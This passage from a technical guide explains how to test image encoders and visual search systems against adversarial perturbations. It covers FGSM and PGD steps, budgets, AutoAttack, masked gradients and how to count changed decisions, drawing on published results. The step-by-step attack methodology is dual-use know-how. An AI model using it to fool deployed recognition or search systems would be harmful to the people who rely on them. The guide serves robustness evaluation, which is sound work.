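This objective tests the attached head and may reveal little about a search system that uses the encoder without it. In *kNN-guided Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Falchi and Amato (2020) trained a label layer on a face encoder and ran targeted PGD attacks through it. They then assumed a recognition system that accepts a face only if its vector lies within a certain distance of an identity's average vector. Only 2.7% of the PGD images came close enough to the target identity, compared with 97.3% when the attack pulled the vector directly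 towards that average.

The contrast is real, but its size depends on the hypothetical distance chosen, and the paper does not state the PGD budget. The untargeted figures, 16.1% for PGD and 88.7% for the direct pull, count an attack as successful only if the face passes for someone else. A person who only wants to avoid being recognised could succeed without passing for anyone else.

### One attack for every task, or one for each

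In a 2025 workshop paper, *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues compare push-away attacks with attacks tailored to one task. Their main target is DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained without labels. It produces one vector that summarises the whole image, called the class token, and one vector for each small square of the image, called a patch token. They kept the encoder fixed and trained one head to classify PascalVOC photographs and another to segment them by labelling every pixel.

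The task-specific attacks use the gradient of a head's loss. The task-agnostic attack uses no head and minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features, after subtracting the average feature vector of a set of training images. Without that subtraction, a component shared by all images can dominate the cosine. The subtraction improved the attack on all four encoders tested, but only slightly on three.

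All the attacks use PGD and aim for the same distortion, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB. That corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.55 on the 0–255 pixel scale, or an L2 norm of about 3.9 for a 224 by 224 image with pixel values scaled to 0–1. Pulfer and colleagues save the altered images as PNG files and reload them before testing, so the results include the effect of rounding pixel values.

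The table gives classification accuracy and segmentation score (the average overlap between predicted and true regions), both in per cent. ViT-S and ViT-B are a smaller and a larger version of DINOv2.

| Attack | ViT-S classification | ViT-S segmentation | ViT-B classification | ViT-B segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Task-agnostic, class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
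| Task-agnostic, patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Task-agnostic, both | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-specific attacks do more damage to their own task, while task-agnostic attacks transfer better to other tasks. The second claim clearly holds in comparison with the segmentation attack, which left classification accuracy above 40%. It is less clear in comparison with the classification attack. On ViT-S, that attack damaged segmentation about as much as the class-token attack did, and on ViT-B it did more damage. The patch-token attack was the best overall, and on ViT-B it even beat the attack designed for segmentation.

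A larger displacement did not always do more damage. The supplement to *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* reports that attacking the last layer's class token on ViT-S lowered its cosine similarity to the clean token to −0.8 and accuracy to 7.5%. Attacking the patch tokens lowered the class token's similarity only to −0.3, but accuracy fell to 0.1%. The classification head may also take the patch tokens as input, which would explain some of the gap. A tester should therefore attack the vector that the system compares. The layer also matters, since attacking the class token at the sixth of twelve layers left accuracy at 91.1%.

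The push-away attack also worked on tasks without a trained head. In white-box tests, it cut DINOv2 ViT-S's mean average precision, which scores how highly relevant images rank, from 67.3 to 1.1 on a benchmark of Oxford buildings at medium difficulty, and CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 55.95% to 0.03%. On ten everyday image classes, examples made on DINOv2 ViT-S lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 90.5% to 82.6%. Examples made on the public DINOv2 left a fully fine-tuned copy at 92.4% accuracy, but a copy fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, fell to 10.4%.

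A reimplementation should add a random start, because the published algorithm begins at the clean image, where the gradient of its cosine loss is zero. The original attack removed nearly all of the model's accuracy, so its code does escape that point, perhaps through rounding error, but another implementation might not.

### Matching the objective to the decision

| Decision under test | Objective | Gradient at the clean input | Main weakness |
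|---|---|---|---|
| Later use of the embedding is unknown | Maximise distance from f(x) | Zero, so use a random start or v₁ | A large movement may change no decision |
| A threshold match with a chosen item | Minimise distance to that item's vector | Normally non-zero | The target may be out of reach |
| Avoiding a threshold match | Reduce similarity to the stored reference | Zero if the reference is the same image | The item may still match another reference |
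| Which item ranks first | Minimise the margin between a and b | Normally non-zero | Depends on the choice of b, so try several |
| Rank of chosen items for an altered query | L_QA+ or L_QA− | Normally non-zero | Costly, and may demand too large a change in rank |
| Rank of an altered stored item | L_CA+ or L_CA− | Normally non-zero | Depends on which queries the tester expects |
| Label by k-NN vote | Smoothed vote | Usually non-zero, but can be very small | Depends on the chosen items and threshold |
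| Linear or zero-shot label | Cross-entropy or score difference | Non-zero unless the head is almost certain | May not carry over to search |
| Cluster with fixed centres | Minimise the margin between two centres | Normally non-zero | Ignores movement of the centres if the system re-clusters |

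## Running the fast-gradient and projected-gradient attacks

Once the tester has an objective, the attack searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises it most. To lower an objective instead, such as a margin, the attack reverses the sign of the gradient. FGM uses the whole budget in one step, while PGD takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient before each.

### One step along the gradient

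Let L be the objective and g its gradient at the clean input x. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

FGM treats this approximation as exact and picks the best δ that the budget allows. Under an L-infinity budget, each input value can move by anything from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. The product g · δ is a sum with one term per input value, and each term is largest when that value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. The best step and its predicted gain are therefore

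δ = ε · sign(g), gain = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. Under an L2 budget, a dot product with a vector of fixed length is largest when the two vectors are parallel, so

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, gain = ε‖g‖₂

The L-infinity step is the FGSM of Goodfellow and colleagues. FGM covers both the L-infinity and L2 steps, but some authors use the name only for the L2 step. A test report that mentions "FGM" should therefore state the norm.

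A linear encoder with four input values might have a margin of 0.12 and a margin gradient of (3, −1, 0.5, −0.5). The absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 5, so an L-infinity budget of ε lowers the margin by 5ε, and the margin reaches zero at ε = 0.12/5 = 0.024. The gradient's length is √10.5 ≈ 3.24, so with an L2 budget it reaches zero at ε = 0.12/3.24 ≈ 0.037.

| Norm of the budget | Perturbation that brings the margin to zero | L-infinity size | L2 size |
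|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.024, 0.024, −0.024, 0.024) | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| L2 | (−0.034, 0.011, −0.006, 0.006) | 0.034 | 0.037 |

The step has to match the norm of the budget, because each perturbation is the smallest possible in its own norm but larger than necessary in the other. If a tester shrinks the L2 perturbation to fit an L-infinity budget of 0.024, the margin falls only to 0.036 and the decision stays the same.

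The example uses the dot product of the query vector and the stored vectors. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the query vector, which changes the size of the margin but not its sign, so the switch happens at the same budgets.

For linear models, FGM finds the worst perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is only roughly linear near the clean input, but FGSM with the same budget still made a maxout network, a type built from piecewise linear units, misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits.

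### Many small steps

PGD for an L-infinity or L2 budget runs as follows.

1. Choose a random starting perturbation δ within the budget. For L-infinity, draw a number between −ε and ε for each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient g of the objective at x + δ.
3. Add a step of size α to δ, which is α · sign(g) for L-infinity and α · g/‖g‖₂ for L2.
4. Project δ back to the budget. For L-infinity, cut every entry that exceeds ε in size back to ε or −ε. For L2, if δ is longer than ε, multiply it by ε/‖δ‖₂.
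5. Clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.
6. Run the search or classifier on x + δ. Keep the perturbation with the best objective so far, and save any perturbation that changes the decision.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the chosen number of iterations, then start again from a new random point. Count the decision as changed if any run changed it.

If δ is (0.06, 0.08), its L2 length is 0.10. An L2 budget of 0.05 halves it to (0.03, 0.04), whereas an L-infinity budget of 0.07 reduces only the second entry, giving (0.06, 0.07).

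Older papers also refer to the Basic Iterative Method, or iterated FGSM. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes it as nearly identical to PGD apart from the random start, so running both adds little.

Now take a query with two input values, and let u and v be the changes to them. Suppose the margin is

m = 0.05 − 0.3u + 0.1v − 4uv

and each change may be at most 0.1 in either direction. The last term makes the effect of each input depend on the other. At the clean input, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.1), so FGM raises u and lowers v by the full budget and ends at (0.1, −0.1). The linear approximation predicts a margin of 0.01 there. The actual margin is 0.05, exactly where it started, because the uv term adds back the 0.04 that the other two terms removed.

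PGD with a step size of 0.04, started at zero to keep the arithmetic simple, makes the same first move but goes less far.

| Step | u | v | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.004 |

After the first step, the gradient is (−0.14, −0.06). Raising v would now lower the margin, so PGD increases v instead of decreasing it. In the third step, u would reach 0.12, but the projection cuts it back to 0.10. The fourth step changes the decision. A fifth step would reach (0.1, 0.1), where the margin is −0.010, the lowest value within the budget.

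### Choosing the step size, iterations and restarts

PGD can fail on the same margin if it starts near the corner (−0.1, −0.1). The margin there is 0.03, and every small move that the budget allows makes it larger, so the run ends at that corner without changing the decision.

The step size can also keep PGD from making progress. From (0.05, −0.09), a step of 0.04 leads to (0.01, −0.05), and the next step leads back. The run can alternate between these points forever, and the margin is 0.044 at both. With a step of 0.02, PGD doesn't get stuck and changes the decision at the eighth step.

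With the larger step, about 64% of random starts in this example reach the switch. A single run would therefore miss the switch more than a third of the time, making the query look robust, but five runs would all miss it only about 0.6% of the time.

Ordinary networks seem easier for PGD to attack than this toy margin. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. Restarts and extra iterations still had an effect on an MNIST network they had trained to resist PGD. All the attacks below used an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

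| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 run | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 89.3% |

The PGD settings that use the least and the most compute give results almost four points apart. A tester comparing two encoders that differ by two or three points therefore has to attack both with the same strong settings.

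To check whether PGD can cover the whole allowed range, multiplying the step size by the number of steps gives the farthest it can move a pixel value. With an L-infinity budget of ε, a value that starts at one end of the range must move 2ε to reach the other. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network, which labels small colour photographs, against PGD with a budget of 8 and 7 steps of size 2, on the 0 to 255 scale. Those steps can move a value by at most 14, slightly less than the full range of 16. When they tested the network with 20 steps of the same size instead of 7, its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8%.

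More steps do not make up for a poor step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, below the highest value they could find. They compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 classifiers trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The most consistently effective version of PGD used ε/4 and momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. When ε is 4/255, ε/4 is 1/255, or one level on the 8-bit scale.

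Changing the objective reduced accuracy more than changing the step rule did. With cross-entropy, that version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84%. With the same step size, maximizing the highest wrong score minus the correct score instead reduced the average to 50.42%. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, lowered each of these averages by about one percentage point.

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations to see whether the success rate rises. If it does, the attack had not converged. For photographs with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 1/255, they expect convergence within 100 to 1,000 iterations. They also report that at least ten random starts work well.

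For an encoder, a step of ε/4, 100 iterations and ten starts is a sensible first setting, which the tester can check by doubling the iterations. On 1,000 queries, this takes a million forward and backward passes if no run stops early. The tester can usually get by with far fewer by running FGM first, then running PGD once on the queries whose decisions FGM did not change, and using the remaining starts only on those still unchanged.

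### Keeping the whole pipeline inside the attack

Before encoding an uploaded picture, a search system usually resizes or crops it, then normalises each colour channel by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. To show what an uploader could do, the attack must add δ to the uploaded picture before these steps and compute the gradient through them.

Applying the budget after normalisation gives the wrong test. If the normalisation divides by 0.25, a pixel change of 4/255 becomes 16/255 in the encoder's input. A tester who limits changes in the encoder's input to 4/255 therefore allows pixel changes of only 1/255, which makes the encoder look much more robust than it is. Clipping the normalised values to the range 0 to 1 is worse, because they are often negative and clipping would damage the picture itself. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, a photograph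 gets a new label with a budget of 0.007 on the scale of the network's input, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store in the original picture.

Resizing affects the two norms differently. Suppose the system shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by averaging blocks of 16 pixels. To change one value in the small picture by 4/255, an attacker can change all 16 original values by 4/255, so the L-infinity budget stays the same. But the L2 length of the change is four times as large in the original picture as in the small one. An L2 budget therefore needs a stated resolution as well as a pixel scale.

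Some operations have no useful gradient. Rounding, for example, is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Carlini and colleagues apply such an operation exactly when computing the output, but compute the gradient as if the operation left its input unchanged. This works when the operation changes its input only a little, as rounding does.

Saving the attacked picture also rounds its values to the 8-bit grid. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 with steps of 1/255 from the clean picture keeps every value on that grid, so saving changes nothing. A budget of 0.03 equals 7.65 grid steps, and rounding can push a change to 8, which exceeds the budget. With a small L2 budget, rounding can instead erase the perturbation. If a change with an L2 length of 0.5 spreads evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture, each value moves by about a third of a grid step, and rounding removes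 every change. Real perturbations are less even, so part of them survives. The safe procedure is to save the picture in the format the system accepts and count the decision on the reloaded copy, as Pulfer and colleagues did.

*Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, lists the attacks they ran on encoders trained without labels. The table gives L-infinity budgets of 0.25 and 1, with 20 or 40 steps for PGD, but no pixel scale. The budgets are probably in units of 1/255, because on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 would let the attack replace any picture with any other. If so, the smaller budget is a quarter of the gap between adjacent 8-bit pixel values, and rounding to 8 bits would erase the perturbation. A test with that budget still measures the encoder's sensitivity, but nobody could carry out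 the attack with an ordinary image file.

### FGSM and PGD on the same classifier

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran both attacks on the same MNIST classifier at seven L-infinity budgets. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01 from a random start, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The classifier was a small convolutional network, so the figures are accuracies on true labels and do not measure how often an encoder's nearest neighbour would change, but they clearly show how the effects of the two attacks diverge.

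| Budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 |

At a budget of 0.02, the attacks differ by 9 of the 10,000 test images. Mądry and colleagues noted that the loss is often close to linear within a small budget, so a single step lands near the point PGD finds. As the budget grows, the gradient at the clean image becomes less reliable and the gap widens. The gap closes again at 0.30 only because FGSM already makes nearly every prediction wrong.

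A tester who tries only a very small or a very large budget could therefore conclude that one step is enough. At a budget of 0.15, however, the classifier is right on 60% of the images under FGSM but only 32% under PGD.

The PGD figures at the larger budgets may still make the classifier look more robust than it is. Twenty steps of 0.01 can change a pixel value by at most 0.20, which is enough to cross the whole allowed range only for budgets up to 0.10. At a budget of 0.30, a pixel that starts at a random point can reach a chosen end of its range only a third of the time. Accuracy at a budget of 0.15 stayed between 32.36% and 32.54% over five random seeds, but this consistency does not show that the attack is the strongest possible.

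Hummel and colleagues also reduced the attacked images to 16 grey levels before classifying them, which raised accuracy at 0.15 from 32.47% to 46.56%. They had computed the perturbations without this rounding step. An attacker who knew about it could include it in the attack, so the gain is an upper estimate of the protection. They present the rounding only as a simple baseline.

### Signs of a faulty run

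A broken attack usually produces a low change rate, and so does a robust encoder. Carlini and colleagues therefore list several results that should make a tester suspect that the attack is broken. The table restates them in terms of changed decisions.

| Result | Why it is suspicious | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| PGD changes fewer decisions than FGM | PGD has the same budget and more chances to use it | The objective at each step, the sign of the step, and a smaller step size |
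| The rate does not rise with the budget | A larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation | Whether the step size grows with the budget, and the pixel scale |
| The rate stays below 100% at an enormous budget | The attack could replace the query with a different picture | The gradient path and the clipping range |
| Random noise or a gradient-free search finds changes that PGD misses | PGD has more information about the encoder | Masked gradients |
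| Doubling the iterations raises the rate | The attack had not converged | More iterations or another step size |

A rate can also be flat because it is already close to 0% or 100%, so it is best to test enough budgets to see the whole curve.

The check at an enormous budget works because, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey. An encoder then gives every query the same vector, so the search returns the same item for all of them, and only queries that already had that item in first place could keep their result. At a budget of 1, the attack can turn the query into an exact copy of another stored picture. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which no classifier could achieve against an attack that turns every picture the same grey.

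A gradient is masked when it gives an attack no useful direction even though harmful perturbations exist. One example is the zero gradient of the push-away objective at the clean input. Masking also comes from rounding steps, saturated units and probabilities so close to 1 that the computer stores them as exactly 1. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 classifier whose scores were so large that nearly all entries of the cross-entropy gradient were zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the scores by a constant left every prediction unchanged, because the highest score stayed the highest, but PGD then found far more adversarial examples. Zero-shot labelling can mask gradients in the same way when its scale τ is small, and a tester can raise τ during the attack without changing any label.

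Searching without gradients is the most direct check for masking. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred inputs. If random search succeeds where PGD failed, the gradients caused PGD's failure. If random search also fails, that proves little, because a random direction rarely points towards a rival.

Randomness inside the encoder also weakens the attack, because each gradient is then computed on a slightly different function. Dropout, which randomly disables units, should be off during the test if it is off in the deployed system. If the deployed system is random, the tester can average several gradients at each step, as Croce and Hein did with 20.

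### AutoAttack as a stronger check

Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack from four attacks so that a tester would not have to tune anything. It counts an input as broken if any of the four succeeds.

The first two use Auto-PGD, which starts with a step size of 2ε and adjusts it at fixed checkpoints, the first after 22% of the iterations. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best value has not improved since then and the step size was not reduced at that checkpoint. After halving, it continues from the best point found. A similar change stopped PGD from moving back and forth in the toy example.

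One of the two runs raises cross-entropy. The other raises the targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR), which pulls the input towards a chosen wrong class t:

−(s_y − s_t) / (s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2)

Here s_y is the score of the correct class, s_t is the score of the target class, and s₁, s₃ and s₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the fraction, so large scores cannot flatten this objective as they flatten cross-entropy. AutoAttack uses it to target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

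The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it. AutoAttack gives each gradient-based run 100 iterations and Square Attack 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic classifiers, most of them from papers that proposed defences. In all but one case, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. The results for three CIFAR-10 classifiers show why one attack is not enough. Each figure is the classifier's accuracy under the attack, and each label names the paper that proposed the classifier.

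| Classifier | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang et al. | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon et al. | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao et al. | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The same algorithm left the Pang classifier with 89.48% accuracy when it used one objective and 0% when it used another. On the Xiao classifier, the attack without gradients was the strongest, which is the sign of masking described above. Combining the four attacks gave an accuracy of 18.50%, lower than any of them gave alone, because different attacks succeeded on different images. A tester who runs several attacks on an encoder should likewise combine the results for each query instead of reporting the best attack's average.

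AutoAttack requires class scores. For an encoder, the tester can choose a set of stored vectors and use the query's cosine similarity to each as its score. The item that ranks first for the clean query serves as the correct class, so no class labels are needed. If another item scores higher after the attack, the nearest neighbour has changed.

Scoring every item in a large collection at every step takes a lot of compute, but the tester can restrict the attack to a few hundred candidates. If the search is exact, this cannot create false successes, because once any candidate overtakes the original nearest neighbour, that neighbour is no longer first in the full collection either. The restricted attack can still miss successes, because an item outside the set might have been easier to move above that neighbour.

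AutoAttack's nine targets may be poor choices for the same reason. The nine items with the highest cosines may all be near-duplicates of the current nearest neighbour, which are hard to move into first place, like item c in the earlier example. Choosing targets by margin divided by gradient length, or dropping near-duplicates from the candidate set, makes the attack more likely to succeed.

The targeted DLR objective needs at least four scores, so it cannot handle a choice between two items. The NIGHTS dataset contains such choices, with human judgments of which of two images looks more like a reference image. The encoder picks the image with the higher cosine similarity to the reference. To attack this choice, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used the two similarities as class scores and perturbed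 the reference with 100 iterations of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.

A CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder matched the human choice 85.1% of the time on clean images. Agreement fell to 0.0% under an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and to 0.1% under an L2 budget of 3. Randomly scrambling the reference would have left about 50% agreement, so the attack was steering the comparison towards the wrong image almost every time. A stronger attack could barely lower these figures. Croce and colleagues also tested encoders trained to resist attack, and one version of ViT-B/32 kept 71.8% agreement in the same setting. Additional restarts and a gradient-free search are worth running there because they may lower that figure further.

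The other objectives fit AutoAttack less well. The distance between a vector and its clean position is a single number rather than a set of scores, so FAB and the DLR objective do not apply. Auto-PGD's step rule still works from a random start because it can increase any objective that has a gradient. For a vote among k neighbours, the tester has to attack the smoothed version of the vote, then check each result against the real one.

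## Counting changed decisions

After an attack, the tester has two results for each query, one for the clean input x and one for the perturbed input x′. Here y is the query's true label, ŷ(x) is the label the system predicts for x, T_k(x) is the k items it ranks highest, and N is the number of queries.

| Measure | Formula | Needs true labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification-change rate | Queries with ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x), divided by N | No |
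| Neighbour-change rate | Queries with T₁(x′) ≠ T₁(x), divided by N | No |
| Attack success rate on correct inputs | Queries with ŷ(x) = y and ŷ(x′) ≠ y, divided by queries with ŷ(x) = y | Yes |
| Robust accuracy | Queries with ŷ(x) = y and ŷ(x′) = y, divided by N | Yes |
| Fall in recall@k | R@k on the clean queries minus R@k on the perturbed queries | Yes |
| Top-k overlap | Items in both T_k(x) and T_k(x′), divided by k, averaged over queries | No |
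| Rank shift | Rank of a chosen item for x′ minus its rank for x | No |

You can compute the classification-change rate without knowing the query's true label, but the system must have labels to predict, either attached to its stored items or given as class prompts.

Top-k overlap suits a search page that shows several results. Clicks drop sharply further down such a page, which is why the survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024) defines robustness in terms of the top K results. If two lists of ten share five items, their overlap is 50%. Some authors instead divide the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across the two lists, which gives 5/15, or 33%. Overlap ignores order, so it stays at 100% when an attack reverses the whole list.

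*QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) counts an attack as successful only if the top-k lists before and after it share no items. For k = 1, the success rate is the neighbour-change rate. A larger k makes success harder, because the attack fails if even one of the original items remains.

Rank shift is how far an item moved. An item that drops from 1st to 41st place has a shift of 40, which takes it off the first page of almost any search engine but matters less than it seems to in a collection of 100 items. To compare collections of different sizes, Zhou and colleagues divide the rank by the number of items. The resulting percentage can overstate an attacker's success, since 0.1% in a collection of a million items is 1,000th place. The percentage also depends on where the item started. They draw the items they want to raise at random, so these start at about 50% on average, and the items they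 want to lower from the top 1%. They also report how often the original first item stays among the first four, which is a more lenient test of the encoder than whether it stays first.

### One count, many rates

In an example with 1,000 queries, the system gives each query the label of its nearest neighbour, and 800 of these labels are correct before the attack. The attack perturbs all 1,000 queries to change their predicted labels, including the 200 that were already wrong.

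| Label before | Label after | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 200 |
| Right | Wrong | 600 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 |
| Wrong | A different wrong label | 90 |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 80 |

The label measures follow from these five counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classification-change rate | (600 + 30 + 90) / 1,000 | 72% |
| Attack success rate on correct inputs | 600 / 800 | 75% |
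| Accuracy on perturbed inputs | (200 + 30) / 1,000 | 23% |
| Robust accuracy | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| Fall in recall@1 | 80% − 23% | 57 points |

Accuracy on perturbed inputs is higher than robust accuracy because the attack accidentally corrected 30 labels. An attacker who wanted wrong answers would have left those 30 queries unperturbed, and accuracy would then have been 20%. The 30 gains also make the fall in recall@1 smaller, since they offset 30 of the 600 losses.

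Published definitions of "attack success rate" give different values for this experiment. For untargeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) counts only inputs that were correct before the attack, which gives 75%. For targeted attacks, it uses the share of all inputs that reach the target label. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of all inputs that end up misclassified, so a classifier that gets every clean input wrong has a 100% attack success rate before any attack. In this experiment, that definition gives 77%, because it includes the 170 queries that were wrong both before and after the attack.

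"Robust accuracy" is ambiguous too. The documentation for HEART, a toolkit for testing models under attack, uses "robust" for performance on all attacked samples (23% here) and "adversarial" for performance on the samples that were correct when clean (200/800, or 25%). The five counts are worth reporting because they let a reader convert between all these figures.

Now suppose that 940 of the 1,000 queries get a different top item, for a neighbour-change rate of 94%. These include all 720 queries with a new label, because the label comes from the top item. Another 220 get a new top item with the same label as the old one, and the remaining 60 keep their top item. The label changes matter when someone is searching for any picture of a dog, and the 94% matters when they want the source of one particular photograph.

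When labels come from the nearest neighbour, the neighbour-change rate can't be lower than the classification-change rate. When several neighbours vote on the label, the neighbour-change rate can be lower, because the vote may change while the nearest neighbour stays the same.

### How precise a rate is

A different sample of 1,000 queries would give a slightly different rate. The Wilson interval estimates this uncertainty for a proportion p measured on n queries:

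(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 720 changes in 1,000 queries, the interval runs from 69.1% to 74.7%. The attack success rate of 75% is based on 800 queries, so its interval is a little wider, from 71.9% to 77.9%.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%. If an attack changes none of 100 decisions, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that the encoder never fails. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 3.7%.

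Both formulas assume that the queries are independent. Attacks on ten photographs of the same shoe tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than attacks on photographs of ten different shoes. Multiple random starts on the same query count as one query.

The interval also does not account for the strength of the attack. A stronger attack might change 900 of the same 1,000 labels, or 90%, which is far outside the interval from 69.1% to 74.7%.

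When comparing two encoders, the tester should run both on the same queries and count those where only one encoder's decision changed. Suppose that, out of 1,000 queries, an attack changes 720 of encoder A's decisions and 690 of encoder B's, with 50 queries changed only for A and 20 only for B. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 4.6, so B did better against this attack even though the encoders' separate intervals overlap.

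### Controls

The easiest control is to submit every clean input twice, processing it the second time exactly like a perturbed one, including saving and reloading the file. The neighbour-change rate should be zero. If it is higher, some part of the pipeline changes results without any attack, and the tester has to find it before interpreting the other rates.

Random noise of the same size as the attack gives a baseline for the rate of changed decisions. If an attack changes the top item for 94% of queries and noise changes it for 60%, the attack's rate mostly reflects a collection full of near-ties. If noise changes it for 1%, the attack's choice of direction accounts for nearly all of the effect. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, PGD often moves most values by close to ε. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has only about 58% of the L2 length of a perturbation that moves every value by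 ε, so adding either ε or −ε to each value at random is a fairer comparison.

One random draw per query estimates how often an undirected change alters the decision. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 draws per input to check whether noise changes any decisions that the attack failed to change. These rates measure different things and should have different names. If the attack gets 30 tries per query (three objectives with ten starts each), it is also useful to report how often at least one of 30 noise draws changes the decision.

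**Exact versus approximate search.** Large systems rarely compare a query with every stored vector. *ARIA* (2022), a study of tracing images to their source, measures recall under attack among two million distractor images, using an approximate index from the FAISS library. The index sorts the vectors into 1,024 cells and compresses them. If each cell held the same number of vectors, searching eight cells would compare the query with only about 16,000 vectors.

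In approximate search, a perturbation can push the query into a different cell of the index, and the search may then miss the original neighbour even though it is still the closest item in the collection. Approximate search also makes some mistakes on clean queries. Running exact search on both the clean and perturbed inputs isolates the changes that come from the encoder, while running approximate search on both shows what users of the deployed system would see. Comparing exact results on clean inputs with approximate results on perturbed ones would mix the encoder's changes with the index's errors.

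Testers often take their queries from the collection itself. Unless they remove each query's own copy, the clean query's nearest neighbour is that copy, with a cosine of 1, and recall@1 is 100% before the attack.

Leaving the query's own copy among the stored items can bias the neighbour-change rate up or down. In the earlier example, the query is at 0 degrees and the stored items are at 20 and −30, so the top result changes after a turn of 5 degrees. With the copy stored at 0 degrees, the top result changes after a turn of 10 degrees. If the closer item were at 2 degrees instead of 20, the change would take 14 degrees without the copy and 1 degree with it.

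The tester should remove the query's stored copy from the results by its identifier. Some evaluation scripts drop the first result instead, which works for clean queries. After an attack, the first result may be a different item, and the script then discards the neighbour it should record. The tester should also remove resized or cropped versions of the query by identifier. In a test of copy detection, the stored copy must stay because finding it is the task.

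The runs with original and altered queries need to search the same collection and return the same number of results per query (k). Longer lists contain more wrong items even if the encoder hasn't changed. The ImageNet test by De Silva and colleagues used unequal lists, retrieving 300 images per original query and 600 per altered one.

**Fixed tie-breaking.** Computers often store similarities with few digits to save time and memory. Between 0.5 and 1, the 16-bit format BF16 has steps of about 0.004, so cosines of 0.940 and 0.941 round to the same number. The software then orders the tied items by an arbitrary rule, such as their position in the file.

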